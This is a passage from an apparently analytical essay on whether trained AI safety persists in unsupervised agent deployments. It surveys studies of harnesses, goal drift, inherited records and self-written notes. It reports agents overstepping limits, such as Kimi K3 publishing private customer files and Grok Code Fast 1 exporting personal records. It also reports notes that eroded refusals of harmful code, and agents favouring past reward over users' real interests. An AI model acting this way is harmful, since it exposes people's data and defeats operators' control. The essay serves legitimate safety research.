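GLM-5.3 is also unusual, since the gap between the best and worst harness was between 6 and 15 points for each of the other ten models. Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness affects the safety of strong models more than that of weak ones. Their evidence is that strong models more often caused harm on a given task in one harness and avoided it in another. The overall rates don't show this clearly, because the two weakest models' rates varied by 8 and 11 points across harnesses.

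The comparison between the two Claude models best supports the idea that training carries over. Opus 4.8 caused harm less often than Opus 4.6 in all four harnesses, by 27 to 37 points. Three of those harnesses came from outside Anthropic, so the improvement extended beyond its own software. However, anyone can download these harnesses, so Anthropic could have trained its models in them. A private harness, such as one a bank had never released, would be a harder test.

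### How a harness can override caution

The differences arise partly because each harness comes with its own instructions. Those in Codex tell the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one test, a user asked Kimi K3, running in Codex, to let people download customer support files without logging in. The model recognised that this would expose private data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, and it published the files. In another run in Codex, Kimi K3 decided that the instructions did not justify bypassing its judgement about safety, and stopped.

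The researchers had switched off Codex's approval requests and Claude Code's permission checks, so the rates describe agents with few safeguards. The agents may also have realised they were being tested, which could have made them either more careful or less. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max did very well.

A model's own developer doesn't necessarily provide the safest harness. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 finished more tasks in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenClaw but behaved less safely, because it took many more actions. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tested seven set-ups for dangers that arrive through stored or shared material. Codex had the best overall score (62.3) and Kimi Code the worst (43.3), but Codex came last on dangers from skills.

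Operators may not notice such differences if they choose a harness by how much work it gets done. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, a model's pass rate in OpenClaw typically differed from its average across five harnesses by only 1.4 points. The largest typical difference was 4.7 points, in Claude Code.

### Long tasks and inherited records

Many invisible deployments run for a long time, so it also matters whether trained behaviour lasts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in OpenCode, which none of the models' developers made. An agent received 12 programming requests in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code argued for the other value.

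When the instruction favoured speed, GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the instruction in every run and choosing the more secure method. When the instruction favoured security, the model rarely broke it. The model's preference for security evidently persisted in another company's harness and was strong enough to override the operator's instructions. This supports the defence, but it isn't wholly reassuring, because someone who can add comments to a company's code could invent a security problem to stop the agent from following legitimate orders.

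Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, was told to protect users' privacy but sometimes exported their personal records after reading comments that the full data would be more useful. The weights carry whatever the developer has instilled, which may not include much concern for privacy. The study used three fairly small models, and its conflicts were somewhat artificial.

In many companies, an agent will also take over work that another model began. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a fictional investment fund. They instructed the models to maximise profit, but messages urged them to favour low emissions. Over 30 steps, all the newer models kept to the profit goal, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted away from it. The researchers then had the newer models continue from GPT-4o mini's record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drift and usually increased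 it, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 returned to the profit goal.

This experiment measured obedience to an instruction, not trained values, and all its inherited records came from a single GPT-4o mini run. But it shows that a new model may adopt its predecessor's mistakes, which could include saved advice to split payments.

### When stored lessons weaken training

Even harmless work can produce notes that make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies that worked. With these strategies in its input, the agent's refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests on which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Its weights had not changed, and nobody had tried to make it less safe.

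*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one way this kind of drift can build up. An agent stores records of work that earned good feedback and later retrieves the ones that resemble its current task. A method that worked in one situation then becomes a general habit, even where it does harm. The payment-splitting agent would fit this description.

Shao and colleagues also tested seven models on 40 invented cases. Each model saw a history of past actions and the feedback on them, then faced a new request. One history showed that customers gave better ratings after refunds, and the agent began offering refunds nobody had asked for. In another, a medical agent had earned good ratings by calming people down, and it advised a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had succeeded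 before over the person's real interests in more than 60 per cent of cases. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often real histories have this effect.

These results seriously weaken the claim that fixed weights guarantee fixed behaviour. A model's behaviour depends on both its weights and its input, and an agent that keeps notes writes part of its own future input. The developer's training may still make a large difference, as the results for the two Claude models suggest, but the developer can't measure how much of that effect remains after an agent has kept notes for six months that the developer has never seen.

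Operators can protect themselves to some extent. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, a system that checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. One model rates the risk of each new skill and marks the unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow those passages but can't add text. The system also ranks skills by usefulness minus risk and retires any that keep leading to harm. In tests with OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. This works without the developer seeing any transcripts, but the operator has to install the system and accept some loss of usefulness in later sessions. A variant that protects usefulness better cut harm by 16.0 points and kept the agent's usefulness within 1.3 points of its level without the system.

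### When training makes behaviour worse

Training on use can make a model worse, although the reconstructed argument assumes it is a good influence. This happened in OpenAI's sycophancy episode and when Cursor accidentally taught its model to make invalid tool calls. An invisible deployment avoids such mistakes only until its operator installs the newly trained model.

Training only for skill can also make models less cautious. Shao and colleagues examined models that had trained on tasks the models set for themselves, with no users involved, and found that every model they tested had become less safe. When they repeated the procedure on two Qwen models and checked them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Another model, which had practised operating a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites.

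Commercial models can also be skilled without behaving safely. When Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, each model completed 97.2 per cent of the harmless twins, but they caused harm on 24.3 and 63.6 per cent of the counted tasks respectively. Training can shape behaviour along with skill, as stated in the third premise, but it does so reliably only when the developer rewards the right behaviour. Transcripts help the developer do that if someone notices what went wrong in them.

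### How unsupervised the learner is

Pope thought a human-like leap would require, among other things, an inner learner that runs "freely without any supervision, limits or interventions" from the outer process. Here the inner learner is an agent that keeps notes, and the outer process is the developer's training. An invisible deployment meets this part of the condition because training never responds to what a particular agent has learned there, much as natural selection never corrected an individual ape's useless habits.

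In other respects, the agent's situation differs from human evolution. The operator can read the agent's notes, delete them or shut the agent down, and evolution had no such operator. Providers may scan the traffic for serious misuse. The agent also starts with weights shaped by a great deal of training on human values, and it uses those same weights to decide which notes to keep. Mowshowitz's objection still applies, because supervision can exist and be too weak. An agent whose operator never reads its notes has roughly the freedom Pope had in mind.

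Pope's conditions also require the inner learner to get billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process. Pope suggests looking for a part of the system that updates about a billion times as often as the outer process. If a service with 250,000 jobs a day saved one note per job, it would make about 45 million changes in six months. Even if a new model released at the end of that time counted as a single outer update, the ratio would fall short of a billion by a factor of about 22. This method also overstates the ratio, because every new model results from a huge number of weight updates.

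Pope also compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no pair to interfere disastrously. One of the advances was letting a model retrieve stored text, which Pope thought would cause complications that ordinary engineering could fix. The evidence on stored lessons fits this fairly well. Notes did interfere with trained caution, and a fairly simple filter removed most of the harm from bad skills. But Pope was writing about developers, who can test a fix and ship it to everyone. In an invisible deployment, that engineering often falls to a company in another business, such as an insurer or a grocer.

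*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* combines Pope's view with Byrnes's fable of the designer who goes away for 100,000 years. It treats the designer's absence as "slack" and concludes that the danger depends on how closely anyone supervises the learning. By this standard, an AI at a bank where staff review every new skill it learns could be safer than one in a consumer service whose developer collects millions of transcripts but examines few.

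In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes doubts that a model can learn without limit from text in its input. Byrnes argues that if anyone did get a language model to keep learning, the learning would come from a program that repeatedly gathers data and updates the weights. If Byrnes is right, notes and skills can improve an agent only up to a point, and an agent on a closed model can't move very far from its training, even if nobody at the developer is watching. The strong gains from self-written tools in ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that this limit may be fairly high for some kinds of task, but those gains came within single games.

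If Byrnes is right, the deployments to worry about are those where operators change the weights. These models could in principle keep improving, and the developer's earlier training protects them least because each update alters the weights it shaped. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power can make such updates, though customers of a closed model usually can't. Cursor already updates weights repeatedly, but its measured gains of 2 to 3 per cent are far from the open-ended learning Byrnes has in mind.
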